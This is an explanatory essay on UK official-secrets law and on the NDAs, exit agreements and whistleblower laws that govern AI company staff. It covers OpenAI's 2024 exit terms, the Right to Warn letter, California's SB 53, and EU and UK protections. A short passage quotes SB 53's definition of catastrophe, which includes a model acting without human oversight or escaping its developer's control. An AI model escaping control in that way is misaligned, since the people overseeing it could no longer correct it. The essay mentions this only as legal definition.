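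Finch changed his plea to guilty on the ninth day. He received twelve months for the leak, to be served concurrently with three years under the 1911 Act for recording the information for a hostile purpose. The judge added eighteen months because he refused to hand over his computer passwords. Without them, she said, nobody could find out what else he had copied or sent, and the resulting harm was "unascertainable".

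The government asked the Court of Appeal for a longer sentence for Finch, a defence contractor. In discussing how serious such offences are, the judges quoted Lord Griffiths's remark in the *Spycatcher* case that a fact which looks trivial to its author may be the missing piece of a hostile agency's jigsaw. Lord Griffiths was defending a blanket rule for intelligence staff, whereas Parliament had decided that prosecutors must prove damage against contractors. The judges were deciding only Finch's sentence, but their reasoning shows how easily the argument for the strictest rule can be applied to people whom Parliament left outside it.

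### The Law Commission's case against the damage test

In 2015 the Cabinet Office asked the Law Commission to review the law on official secrets. The Commission's consultation paper of February 2017 argued that the need to prove damage could prevent prosecutions, and was most likely to do so for the most serious leaks.

Suppose an official reveals that an enemy can detect British submarines in certain waters. A foreign navy that reads this in a newspaper cannot be sure that it is true or that the weakness remains. To prove damage, the prosecution has to call an expert to confirm that the weakness is real and explain why it matters. That evidence may help the foreign navy more than the leak did. The government may therefore decide not to prosecute, and the more valuable the secret, the stronger its reason not to.

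Ministers had foreseen this in 1988 and created the class test for intelligence material because of it. But people the Law Commission consulted said that even proving harm from a general category of information could be an "insurmountable barrier". The Commission did not say which of them held this view, or describe any leak that had gone unpunished.

The paper also argued that the damage tests could be unfair. Whether a leak does harm is largely beyond the leaker's control, so two officials who behave in the same way may be treated differently. Parliament had dealt with a similar problem in the Fraud Act 2006, which punishes dishonest conduct whether or not it deceives anyone. The Law Commission therefore suggested punishing officials who disclosed protected information knowing, or having reasonable grounds to believe, that it was "capable of" causing damage. It would have kept strict liability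 for intelligence staff, and provisionally rejected a public interest defence.

The convictions of Keogh and Finch count against the strongest version of this argument, since in both cases a court examined very sensitive material in private. But they do not refute it, because when the government decides that a trial would reveal too much, there is no trial, and outsiders are unlikely ever to hear about the decision. The public record is therefore little help in estimating how often this has happened.

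### What the campaigners objected to

*The Law Commission consultation on Protection of Official Data* (2017), by the Campaign for Freedom of Information and ARTICLE 19, criticised this reasoning in detail. The Campaign had helped Richard Shepherd draft his 1988 Bill, and ARTICLE 19 is a free-expression charity.

The paper quoted two sources for its claim that damage tests obstruct prosecutions. One was an American official's personal memorandum about American law. The other was a passage from *Shayler*, which the paper attributed to a judge who had not sat in the case. Lord Hope wrote the passage, and he was explaining why requiring proof of harm would be a problem in prosecutions of intelligence staff. The 1989 Act has never required such proof in those cases, so his point did not apply to the offences that the paper wanted to change.

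The campaigners also suggested that the government might avoid a trial because the leak had exposed careless handling of secrets or misconduct. They asked why private hearings were not enough. Tribunals deciding freedom of information appeals had met in closed session to consider drone strikes, special forces and intelligence sharing with allies, and the campaigners knew of no complaint that those hearings had done damage.

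Private hearings reduce much of the worry about publicity, but not all of it. The jurors and lawyers still learn the secret, and a foreign government can tell from a conviction that the document was genuine and important. For some secrets, that confirmation may be what the UK government most wants to avoid.

The campaigners' best point, I'd say, was about the remedy — and it needs no secret evidence to assess.

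A prosecutor who must show that information was "capable of" causing damage still has to explain how the damage could happen, so the same secrets might come out in court. The change's larger effect would be to make more disclosures criminal. The campaigners gave the example of an official who mentions that the lock on an office door sometimes fails. The official might commit an offence because a burglar could take advantage, however unlikely that was.

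The proposal also fitted badly with the Freedom of Information Act 2000. Under the Act, departments can often withhold information only if releasing it would be likely to do harm, and courts take "likely" to mean a "very significant and weighty chance". In one appeal, the Home Office argued that naming police informants from 1890 to 1910 might expose their descendants to attack. The tribunal thought such harm barely conceivable, though another exemption kept the names secret. A possibility that remote might have satisfied the proposed test, in which case an official could have gone to prison for leaking something that anyone could get by asking.

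The Campaign for Freedom of Information and ARTICLE 19 illustrated the need for a public interest defence with the nerve agent experiments at Porton Down, a government laboratory, in the 1950s. Scientists told volunteers that the tests were planned to avoid any danger, and continued the programme after one man died in 1953. The minister responsible misinformed even the Prime Minister. Without a public interest defence, a scientist who revealed something equally grave today could go to prison for warning the people at risk.

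### What changed in the 2020 report

The Law Commission received more than 1,200 responses, and its final report in September 2020 differed from the 2017 paper in important ways.

| | 1989 Act | 2017 proposals | 2020 recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials outside the intelligence services | Damage test for most offences | Knowledge, or reasonable grounds to believe, that the disclosure was capable of damage | A fault element for Parliament to choose, such as knowledge or belief that the disclosure would cause damage |
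| Journalists and other civilians | Damage test for most offences | Damage test, though critics read the proposal as removing it | Damage test |
| Public interest defence | None | None | For civilians and officials |
| Where officials can report wrongdoing | Existing official channels | Existing channels, with one more for intelligence staff | A new independent commissioner |

Recommendation 11 would replace the damage test for officials with an explicit fault element. Prosecutors could then use evidence of what the official knew, such as training records, warnings or private messages, without proving the leak's effects. The Law Commission said that some of its evidence for the change was classified, and published invented examples to illustrate it. This partly answers the complaint that the Commission had no evidence, but readers still cannot check how often the problem behind the recommendation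 arises.

A fault element would change who is guilty. Depending on the wording Parliament chose, an official who leaked a harmless paper believing it would cause damage could be convicted, while one who honestly thought a dangerous paper was harmless might be acquitted. It also would not always keep secrets out of court. If Pasquill had said he thought his leaks were harmless, the prosecution would have had to show that he thought otherwise, and the court could soon have been back to discussing what harm the documents might do.

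In Recommendation 32, the Law Commission proposed an independent commissioner to investigate reports of serious wrongdoing that officials could not otherwise disclose without risking an offence. The commissioner would need to act quickly and have the power to compel departments to cooperate. Officials could already go to the police or Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, among others, but the Law Commission asked how many bodies someone with an urgent concern should have to approach before one investigated.

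Under recommendation 33, defendants would escape conviction if they proved, on the balance of probabilities, that it was in the public interest for the recipient to have the information and that they had disclosed it in an acceptable way. The Law Commission expected officials to need this defence rarely if the commissioner worked well. It also argued that the defence would protect the public interest better than a damage test does.

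That is true of a leak that does harm but exposes something worse, the case David Steel raised in 1988, though it is less true of a leak that does no harm and reveals nothing important. Under a damage test the prosecution must prove its case, whereas under the new defence the official would have to justify the disclosure. The three recommendations therefore depend on one another. A government that adopted only the first would make convictions easier and give officials nothing in return.

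### Secrecy outside the 1989 Act

Ministers presented the 1989 Act as a liberalising measure, but it has always existed alongside other laws that punish leaks. The Law Commission counted over 120 other offences of disclosing information without authority. Most do not require proof of damage, and some of those about national security carry longer sentences than the 1989 Act.

According to Butler, about 90 of these offences date from after 1989. They began on the day the Act came into force, with one protecting taxpayers' information. Later laws covered critical infrastructure and the growing amount of data that central and local government hold. As a result, secrecy has "slipped back" over much of the information Parliament had released from the criminal law.

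Many of these offences protect private people. There is good reason not to require proof of harm when a tax official discloses somebody's income, because that person has an interest in privacy even if nothing worse follows. But Butler argues that the offences also strengthen the state's control over information and routinely leave out a public interest defence. The Law Commission recommended a full review of them but thought it less urgent than its other proposals. Butler thinks the Commission was wrong to give the review lower priority, because a public interest defence in the 1989 Act would not help an official charged under one of these other offences.

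### The law after the National Security Act 2023

The National Security Act 2023 replaced the Official Secrets Acts of 1911, 1920 and 1939, and took up many of the Law Commission's proposals on spying. The 1989 Act remains in force, although Green (2026) mistakenly wrote in *Is the National Security Act too vague?* that Parliament had repealed all four Official Secrets Acts. The damage test described above therefore still applies when an official leaks a defence paper to a British newspaper with no foreign power involved.

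The new Act makes it an offence to obtain or disclose protected information for or on behalf of a foreign power when this is prejudicial to the safety or interests of the United Kingdom. It also makes it an offence to materially assist a foreign intelligence service in activities relating to the UK. Green notes that prosecutors do not have to show any prejudice to the country for this second offence.

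The prominent cases since 2023 have concerned spying. Eight people were convicted of espionage offences in the year to September 2025, some under the 1911 Act, according to Parallel Parliament's *Espionage* (2025). Another prosecution under that Act, of two researchers accused of spying for China, collapsed before trial, apparently because of difficulty proving that China was an "enemy". Prosecutors blamed the government. These cases do not test the 1989 Act, but they show that elements of a secrets offence other than damage can also depend on what the government is willing to say in court.

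The 2023 Act did not adopt recommendations 11, 32 or 33, and there has been no clear sign since of a Bill that would.

### George Blake's royalties

The state can also punish a breach of secrecy through contract law. George Blake, an intelligence officer who had spied for the Soviet Union, escaped from a British prison in 1966 and published his memoirs in 1990 while living in Moscow. When he joined the service, he had signed an undertaking not to disclose official information. In *Attorney General v Blake* (2000), the House of Lords awarded the Crown the royalties his publisher still owed him.

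The information in the book was no longer secret, and the government did not have to show that publishing it had caused any loss. Damages for breach of contract normally compensate the claimant for a loss, so the Lords had to justify taking the author's profit instead. They stressed that the remedy was exceptional and relied on the Crown's special interest in stopping intelligence officers from profiting by breaking their undertakings. An ordinary employer could not count on the same remedy. But the case shows that a secrecy contract can cost someone a lot of money even when the disclosure would not have been an offence under a damage test.

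## Confidentiality agreements at AI companies

Few of the contracts that restrict what AI company staff can say are public. The best documented is the exit agreement that OpenAI gave departing employees until May 2024. Employees who refused to sign it, or who signed and later criticised the company, risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the threat within a week of the first press report. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published policies promising not to punish staff for raising concerns, though confidentiality agreements still forbid most public disclosures.

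### What staff sign

New employees usually sign a confidentiality agreement when they join, and its duties continue after they leave. Some companies have also asked departing employees to sign a second agreement giving up legal claims against the company. Besides confidentiality terms, these agreements can contain a non-disparagement clause, which forbids employees to criticise the company even on the basis of public facts. For example, someone who calls the company reckless, citing only its published reports, breaks this clause without revealing anything confidential.

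A company can respond to a breach by dismissing the employee or suing, but equity is often the largest sum at stake. AI companies pay staff partly in shares that vest, or are earned, in stages. Employees who leave early lose their unvested shares even if they have broken no rule. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in 2026 after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Equity can therefore discourage criticism even without a clause forbidding it, because employees who damage the company's reputation also reduce the value of their own shares.

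Whistleblower laws do not explicitly protect equity, although some past cases have covered compensation for it, according to the *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) from AIWI, a non-profit that advises AI company insiders. The guide adds that employers can also retaliate through visa sponsorship, a serious risk in an industry with many foreign staff.

### The terms of OpenAI's exit agreement

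A departing employee received a letter and a document called a General Release. Under the letter, anyone with vested shares had to sign a release within 60 days "in order to retain such Units". The release became void if the employee did not sign it within seven days. In return for signing, the employee kept shares they had already earned.

The main restrictions in the OpenAI release were these:

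- Employees could not disclose proprietary information "or anything relating to it" without written consent from the Chief Operating Officer. The examples of such information included "staffing, practices, contract provisions and philosophies".
- They could not make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to anyone in a manner "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". The clause had no end date and no exception for statements that were true.
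- They had to keep the terms of the agreement secret "now and forever". They could tell a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and their immediate family, but were liable if any of those people told somebody else.
- They gave up a long list of legal claims, including claims about whistleblowing, as far as the law allowed.

The agreement exempted dealings with government agencies, information about sexual harassment and workers' legal right to act together over their working conditions. The words "reasonably calculated to harm" might also have protected a measured warning about safety, but an employee who relied on them would have risked losing the shares if a private arbitrator interpreted the phrase differently.

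According to the first Vox report, quoted in Willison (2024), even acknowledging that the agreement existed violated it. The agreement's wording is slightly narrower, covering its "terms", but a cautious signatory would probably have assumed that this included its existence.

OpenAI also pressured people who hesitated. One employee who asked for two more weeks to review the papers received an email that said "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity", according to Vox. Another refused the first agreement and hired a lawyer. The company then stopped threatening to cancel his shares and told him instead that he would be unable to sell them. OpenAI was a private company, so staff could usually sell shares only in tender offers, which the company organised. If he could never sell his shares, they would be worth very little in practice.

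### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal and the company's reversal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher and resigned two years later. He refused to sign a non-disparagement clause, at an expected cost of about $2 million in equity, according to TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo*. By his estimate, this was at least 85% of his family's net worth. Refusing preserved his right to criticise the company but not to reveal its secrets, because the confidentiality agreement from the start of his job still applied.

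Vox reported on the exit terms on 17 May 2024. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised the next day. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. On 22 May Vox published documents that made it hard to believe he had not known. Altman had signed the 2023 incorporation papers of the company that held the staff's equity, and those papers allowed it to cancel former employees' shares and to choose who could take part in tender offers. Another executive, Jason Kwon, admitted in a message to staff that the provision dated from 2019 and said the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

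OpenAI then told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, whether or not they had signed. It removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and released most former staff from existing ones, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual" (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses*, 2024). In a mutual clause, the company also promises not to criticise the employee. Senior people are more likely to have negotiated one, so the exception may have kept some of the best-informed former staff quiet.

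Mowshowitz (2024), in *OpenAI Fallout*, argued that the reversal was probably not legally binding, because OpenAI had announced it in a message and had not signed new agreements. He also pointed out that the company had not given up its control over tender offers. OpenAI told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked and that it did not expect this to change, which is some reassurance but not a promise to people who criticise the company.

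### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

In June 2024, anonymous whistleblowers complained to the American financial markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), about OpenAI's agreements. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024) explains that an SEC rule forbids companies from impeding people from reporting possible securities violations to the agency. The rule applies to the wording of contracts, so a company can break it without punishing anyone.

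*Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, 2024) lists four violations that the whistleblowers' lawyers alleged. They said that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC, that staff needed the company's consent to give confidential information to federal authorities, that the agreements were themselves secret, and that staff had to give up the rewards Congress offers whistleblowers. The lawyers asked the SEC to fine OpenAI for every improper agreement, inspect all the company's contracts that contained an NDA, and make it tell past and present staff about their rights.

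The exit agreement that Vox published supports these allegations only in part. It made staff keep its terms secret, but it also said that nothing in it prevented them from giving information to a federal agency's investigation. It did make them give up any money from OpenAI that resulted from such an investigation. The SEC, not the employer, pays whistleblower rewards, so it is arguable whether that clause covered them. The complaint also concerned contracts that staff had signed to get their jobs, and the exit agreement cannot settle what those said. OpenAI insisted that it had never tried to bar disclosures to regulators, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*

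The SEC responded to the complaint, but The Washington Post could not determine whether the agency had opened an investigation (*OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*). In August Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to Altman to ask for the revised agreements. Grassley (2024) also asked how many employees had requested permission to give information to federal authorities since 2023, and how often OpenAI had agreed. Those figures would have shown how the consent clause worked in practice.

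### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Eleven of the thirteen had worked at OpenAI. The four who still worked there signed anonymously, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any company to sign by name. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because they "focus on illegal activity" and many AI risks were not yet regulated.

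The signatories asked companies to accept four principles:

- A company should not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or use vested equity to punish it.
- It should provide an anonymous way to raise such concerns with its board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation.
- It should let staff raise concerns about its technology with the public as well as with those bodies, provided that they protect trade secrets.
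- It should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth principle is by far the most demanding. The signatories accepted that staff should avoid releasing secrets unnecessarily and should try an anonymous process first once an adequate one existed. Until then, they thought staff should be free to go to the public. Richard Shepherd's Bill of 1988 also made civil servants try internal procedures first, but it required evidence of serious misconduct, whereas the letter covered any "risk-related" information, however small the risk. Almost any document about an AI model's abilities could meet that description, so a company had reason to worry about how staff would use the right to go public.

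Jacob Hilton, another signatory, credited OpenAI for dropping its non-disparagement terms but said that staff might still fear "being fired and sued for damages", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*. Signing does not seem to have ended anyone's career in the field. AIWI reports that Nanda still works at Google DeepMind and that two of the former OpenAI staff now work at Anthropic. However, these people were willing to sign publicly, and the letter made criticisms without revealing secrets.

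### What the companies promise now

OpenAI published its internal whistleblowing policy in October 2024 and replaced it in January 2026 with a much longer one. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) tells staff that they are "always free to report concerns to an outside authority" without warning the company first. It promises protection from retaliation for reports in good faith, which it defines as a reasonable belief that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs more attention. As written, a safety concern can be about any risk of harm to customers, other people or society, a far lower danger threshold than the one in California's SB 53.

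The promise covers only disclosures to an "outside authority", which means Congress, law enforcement, regulators and other government bodies. It does not cover disclosures to independent researchers or journalists, and the policy lists "media leaks" as an example of misconduct. OpenAI has therefore not accepted the fourth principle of the open letter. According to an appendix for the European Union, the law there may protect public disclosure, for example if an earlier report did not lead to timely action or the danger to the public is imminent. An OpenAI employee in an EU country might therefore have legal protection for a disclosure that the company would treat as misconduct in San Francisco.

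The policy also separates safety concerns from misconduct. Staff who report misconduct can expect an investigation. When someone escalates a safety concern, the compliance team checks whether the right people made the decision with enough information. Under the policy, this is not a formal investigation. That is understandable, because colleagues often disagree honestly about risk. But a dangerous decision would pass this check if the manager who made it had all the facts.

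In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the non-profit AIWI called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive public policy at any frontier AI company. But it found no appeals procedure, and it warned that internal policies do not usually give employees enforceable rights, since American employment contracts tend to preserve the company's freedom to dismiss. AIWI cites research in which internal whistleblowers accounted for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This figure partly reflects how many people report internally, so it does not show that internal reports are riskier than external ones, but it does show that using the company's own channel does not guarantee protection from retaliation.

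Anthropic's published policy is narrower. It covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for testing and safeguarding its models as they become more capable, and leaves other misconduct to unpublished policies, according to AIWI. It could still help the employee with the document about a safety test. If the company's rules required the test, cutting it short would be reportable even if it broke no law. AIWI also says that Anthropic has removed non-disparagement terms from its standard agreements and said it will not enforce old ones against employees who raise safety concerns.

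Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published whistleblowing policies by January 2026. Google's general code of conduct does include reporting channels and a ban on retaliation, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), a comparison of eight AI companies. Outsiders cannot assess unpublished policies, even if they are good, and job applicants cannot compare them before accepting an offer.

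### Trade secrets and dangers that break no law

Trade secret law applies even to employees who have not signed a confidentiality agreement. The Institute for Law & AI defines a trade secret as information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner makes reasonable efforts to protect.

Under the federal Economic Espionage Act of 1996, stealing a trade secret carries up to ten years in prison, or fifteen if the theft is meant to benefit a foreign government, compared with two years under the British Acts of 1911 and 1989. But for the ten-year offence, a prosecutor must show that the defendant meant to use the secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and knew or intended that this would injure the owner. That covers an engineer who sells training methods to a rival, but probably not an employee who gives a reporter a memo about a safety test for no reward.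 The more realistic danger for that employee is a civil suit.

The memo might not be a trade secret. The fact that managers cut a test short has little value to competitors, although the detailed results might have some. The employee's contract forbids disclosure either way, because it covers all confidential information, whether or not it is valuable.

The Institute for Law & AI traces the immunity for confidential reports to an official or a lawyer to the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. The immunity applies only if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It can therefore cover an employee who takes the company's secrets to a regulator because the company seems to have committed fraud, but not one who does so because the model is dangerous, when the company appears to have done nothing illegal.

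Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, give an example of how this could happen. A company learns from an internal test that users can get a new model to plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company releases the model with safeguards that its own staff think are easy to defeat, and publicly misdescribes the test results. A prosecutor might find a broad criminal law that applied after a disaster, but until then the illegality is "at the very least highly uncertain", so an employee who warned the government could not count on protection. They compare this with Napster, the file-sharing service founded in 1999, because courts took years to decide whether such services were legal. New state laws cover some of these dangers.

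OpenAI's policy lets staff report any good-faith concern to an outside authority, but OpenAI (2026) says that revealing trade secrets remains forbidden "subject to the right to make protected disclosures". If no law has been broken and no statute protects the report, it is unclear whether the employee could hand over the technical evidence that makes the warning credible.

### The companies' case for secrecy

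The strongest reason for strict rules is to protect model weights, the numbers a model learns during training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to develop it, and nobody can recall the copies. A court that had to wait for the company to prove actual harm could do little by then. A flat ban on disclosing weights is therefore easy to defend, even for someone who finds section 2 of the 1911 Act absurd.

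The Institute for Law & AI also argues that if the law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could obtain a rival's methods by hiring one well-placed employee who called the disclosure a warning. Developers would then have less reason to invest in research. Evidence of a dangerous capability can also help attackers, which is a reason to give it to an official who can check it in confidence rather than to a newspaper.

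These arguments justify secrecy about weights, training methods, security systems and the most dangerous test results, but not a non-disparagement clause, which restricts opinions and published facts. They give little support to keeping the existence of a danger secret, as opposed to its technical details. The signatories of the open letter accepted that companies should protect trade secrets. The two sides disagree mainly about documents that combine evidence of a danger with valuable or hazardous detail, and about who should decide whether the public sees them.

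### Duties owed to the state

OpenAI justifies its ban on revealing trade secrets partly by the technology's "implications for U.S. national security", but the duty still comes from a contract with the company. Employees who hold a US security clearance, including any who help an agency test a model against classified knowledge of weapons, owe a separate duty to the government. They sign a non-disclosure agreement with it, and disclosing classified information can be a crime even if their employer permits it. It is unclear how many AI company employees hold a clearance.

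In Britain, prosecutors could use the 1989 Act against an AI engineer who leaked details of work for the Ministry of Defence, as they did against Simon Finch, but they would have to prove damage. The engineer's employer could sue under an NDA over the same disclosure without proving damage.

### The contracts compared with section 2

These contracts are about as broad as section 2, and OpenAI's exit agreement was broader in one respect. A retired civil servant could criticise government policy as harshly as they liked if they used no official information, but a former OpenAI employee who had signed the agreement could not safely criticise the company even when relying only on its press releases. The contracts are narrower in another respect, because they bind only the people who sign them. Section 2 also made it a crime to knowingly receive an unauthorised disclosure, although trade secret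 law can reach some people who receive company secrets.

The Institute for Law & AI suggests that some companies write very broad NDAs simply to be safe, rather than to hide wrongdoing. Whitehall similarly found it easier to forbid all unauthorised disclosure than to decide which information mattered. These NDAs can deter staff from speaking as much as ones meant to hide wrongdoing. Bullock and Arnold note that the threat of a lawsuit can silence people even if a court would eventually refuse to enforce the contract.

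The evidence on deterrence at OpenAI is mixed. According to Vox, most departing employees gave in to the pressure to sign. But one who signed and went on to work on independent model testing said, in a statement collected in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, that a strict reading of the clause had seemed too absurd to be the intended one. They had probably never thought that the company could take the shares back. A threat deters only people who notice and believe it, so those who read their contracts most carefully may have been the most constrained.

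OpenAI says it never took back anyone's vested equity, so any effect the clause had over about five years came from the threat of enforcement. Section 2 of the 1911 Act also worked mainly by making people cautious, but the Attorney General could be questioned in Parliament about each prosecution. A company does not have to explain to anyone whom it chooses to pursue.

Senior people can also speak about matters that their staff can't. Ministers could authorise themselves to speak, while under OpenAI's agreement a former employee needed written consent from an executive. In May 2024 Altman discussed the contents of the exit papers on social media, but a former employee who had signed them would have breached the agreement by replying with the exact wording.

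Officials charged under section 2 could hope for a sympathetic jury, as Ponting's acquittal showed. A former OpenAI employee in a similar position would not have had a jury, because the company's release contained an arbitration clause.

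## Laws that protect AI staff who report dangers

Congress has passed no whistleblower law for AI workers, and most state laws protect only people who report lawbreaking. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) lists the federal laws that cover particular industries, such as aviation, food safety, nuclear power and mining. AI staff have to fit their concerns into laws written for other purposes. For example, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act may protect employees of publicly traded companies who report securities fraud, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. The whistleblowers who complained about OpenAI to the SEC similarly argued that a company misleads its investors when it breaks its public safety commitments. Wilson and colleagues point out that this argument does not help staff at a company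 that made no commitments.

Forty-four states also forbid some dismissals that violate public policy, but courts have required the worker to identify a specific statute that the employer broke. When the employer has broken no law, AI staff who report a danger therefore depend on a few statutes that protect such reports.

### California's two statutes

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees in general, but only when they report a violation of law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) added protections for staff at AI companies. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the Institute for Law & AI, describes the result as tiered. Any employee can safely report that a developer has violated SB 53, but only "covered employees", whose jobs involve dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, can safely report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law.

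The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) finds it unclear who counts as a "covered employee". Someone who runs safety tests plainly qualifies, but an engineer who trains the model and notices the same danger may not. The draft bill also covered contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers, which LawAI thought close to ideal because outside testers often learn of risks early. The legislature dropped these groups from the final text, leaving only employees.

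The legislature did, however, extend the draft's protection to contracts. The draft had banned only a "rule, regulation, or policy" against reporting, and the Institute warned that this would probably not cover an NDA with an individual employee. The enacted version adds the word "contract", so a developer may not enter into an agreement that stops a covered employee from making a protected report. For everyone else, section 1102.5 still mentions only rules, regulations and policies.

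Developers must also tell covered employees about these rights, either by a workplace notice or in writing every year. This requirement may matter as much as the ban itself. Wilson and colleagues quote a survey in which one AI employee knew of no government channel for whistleblowers and believed that using one would have breached a confidentiality agreement.

A covered employee may report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. This list omits California's Office of Emergency Services, even though that office accepts incident reports from both the companies and the public. An employee worried about a danger that breaks no law would be safer using the Attorney General's hotline.

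Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to each person who reports through it, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter. Workers need only an honest belief in the danger to use the channel, but the ban on retaliation protects them only if they had reasonable cause for that belief. A worker could therefore use the channel properly and still lose a retaliation case if the company identified them.

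In court, a covered employee must show that the report contributed to the dismissal or other penalty. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. A judge can order temporary relief before the trial, and an appeal does not suspend that order. The judge must consider the chilling effect on colleagues when deciding whether to grant this relief. The judge can also award legal fees to an employee who wins.

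The public cannot obtain these reports through records requests. The Attorney General may pass them to other parts of government after considering trade secrets and security. From 2027, the Attorney General must also publish an anonymised summary every year. No one has yet published a count of how many people have used the law.

### How California defines a catastrophe

A covered employee who reports a danger under SB 53 needs reasonable cause to believe all of the following:

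1. The developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety.
2. The danger comes from a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage.
3. A single incident would do all this harm.
4. In that incident, the model would give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user.

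Under SB 53, a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage. The law also does not cover the risk from information that a model provides if people can find much the same information from a source other than an AI model.

The last condition on the list excludes some very serious dangers. In criticising the draft, the Institute for Law & AI imagined a model that gives extremely effective advice on building conventional explosives and using them in terrorist attacks. The enacted text also excludes this danger, because conventional explosives are not on the list of weapons and a human would carry out the attack. SB 53 also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the company could probably lie about a test that revealed this danger without violating that ban, because the danger falls outside the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

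Bullock and Arnold's cyberattack example, in which a company releases a model that its own evaluators consider dangerous, has a similar problem. They put the damage at tens of millions of dollars, far below a billion. If criminals directed the attacks themselves, the condition about human oversight would also exclude the case, however many people were hurt.

An employee in this position may do better to check whether the company has followed its own rules. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation. If the framework required the safety test that the leaked document shows managers cutting short, the company would have violated SB 53. Any employee in California, covered or not, could then report the violation to a government agency under section 1102.5 without having to estimate casualties.

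This is probably the most useful protection California offers, but it depends on how specific the company's framework is. If the company promised to run a named test before every release, staff can report that it skipped the test. They have much less to report if it promised only "appropriate" testing, so company lawyers will presumably prefer the vaguer wording.

### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois protect workers in every industry who report dangers. Section 740 of New York's Labor Law covers an employee who reasonably believes that the employer's activity breaks the law or poses a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It also covers former employees and individuals working as independent contractors. The worker must usually make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body, but not if, for example, the danger is imminent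 and serious or the worker reasonably expects the employer to destroy evidence.

The Illinois Whistleblower Act sets a similar danger threshold but requires only a good-faith belief. An employee who sincerely misreads a test result could therefore have protection in Illinois but not in New York if a reasonable person would have read the result correctly.

Neither statute expressly makes a conflicting NDA unenforceable, although a court might refuse to enforce one on public policy grounds. They also give little protection to the many AI staff who work in California. From 1 January 2027, new AI laws in both states will impose safety duties on frontier developers, so staff there should have more violations to report.

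### The EU directive and the AI Act

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers far more people than the American laws. Besides employees, it includes contractors, subcontractors' staff, volunteers, trainees, shareholders, job applicants and former workers. Each member state implements it through its own laws, so the procedures and penalties vary.

Like section 1102.5, the directive protects only reports of breaches of law, in this case EU law. Article 87 of the EU's AI Act applies it to breaches of that Act from August 2026. But the Act makes many dangers reportable as breaches, because it requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. An employee in Paris with the document about the shortened test could argue that the company had failed to evaluate its model properly, without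 having to show that anyone was likely to be hurt. The directive also counts conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule as a breach, even if it is not strictly unlawful.

Workers need reasonable grounds to believe their information is true. They can go to a public authority without telling their employer first. They can go to the press if an authority has failed to act in time, or if they have reasonable grounds to fear an imminent danger to the public, retaliation by the authority or a cover-up. No contract can remove these rights, and a worker who breaks an NDA is not liable if they reasonably thought the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. The directive does not affect national rules on classified information.

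### Britain's Act of 1998

Richard Shepherd, whose Bill on official secrets the government defeated in 1988, succeeded with the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998. The Act protects workers who reasonably believe that a disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger. One kind is a likely danger to the health or safety of "any individual", even if no law has been broken. A risk to one person is therefore enough, whereas California's law requires a risk to more than 50.

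The Act controls disclosure mainly through the choice of recipient, and its conditions become stricter as the information travels further from the employer:

- Workers who tell their employer, or a lawyer from whom they are seeking advice, need only the reasonable belief described above.
- Workers who tell a regulator on an official list must also reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and within that regulator's remit.
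- Workers who tell anyone else, such as a journalist, must in addition act reasonably and not for personal gain. They must also have raised the matter with the employer or regulator already, or have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up.
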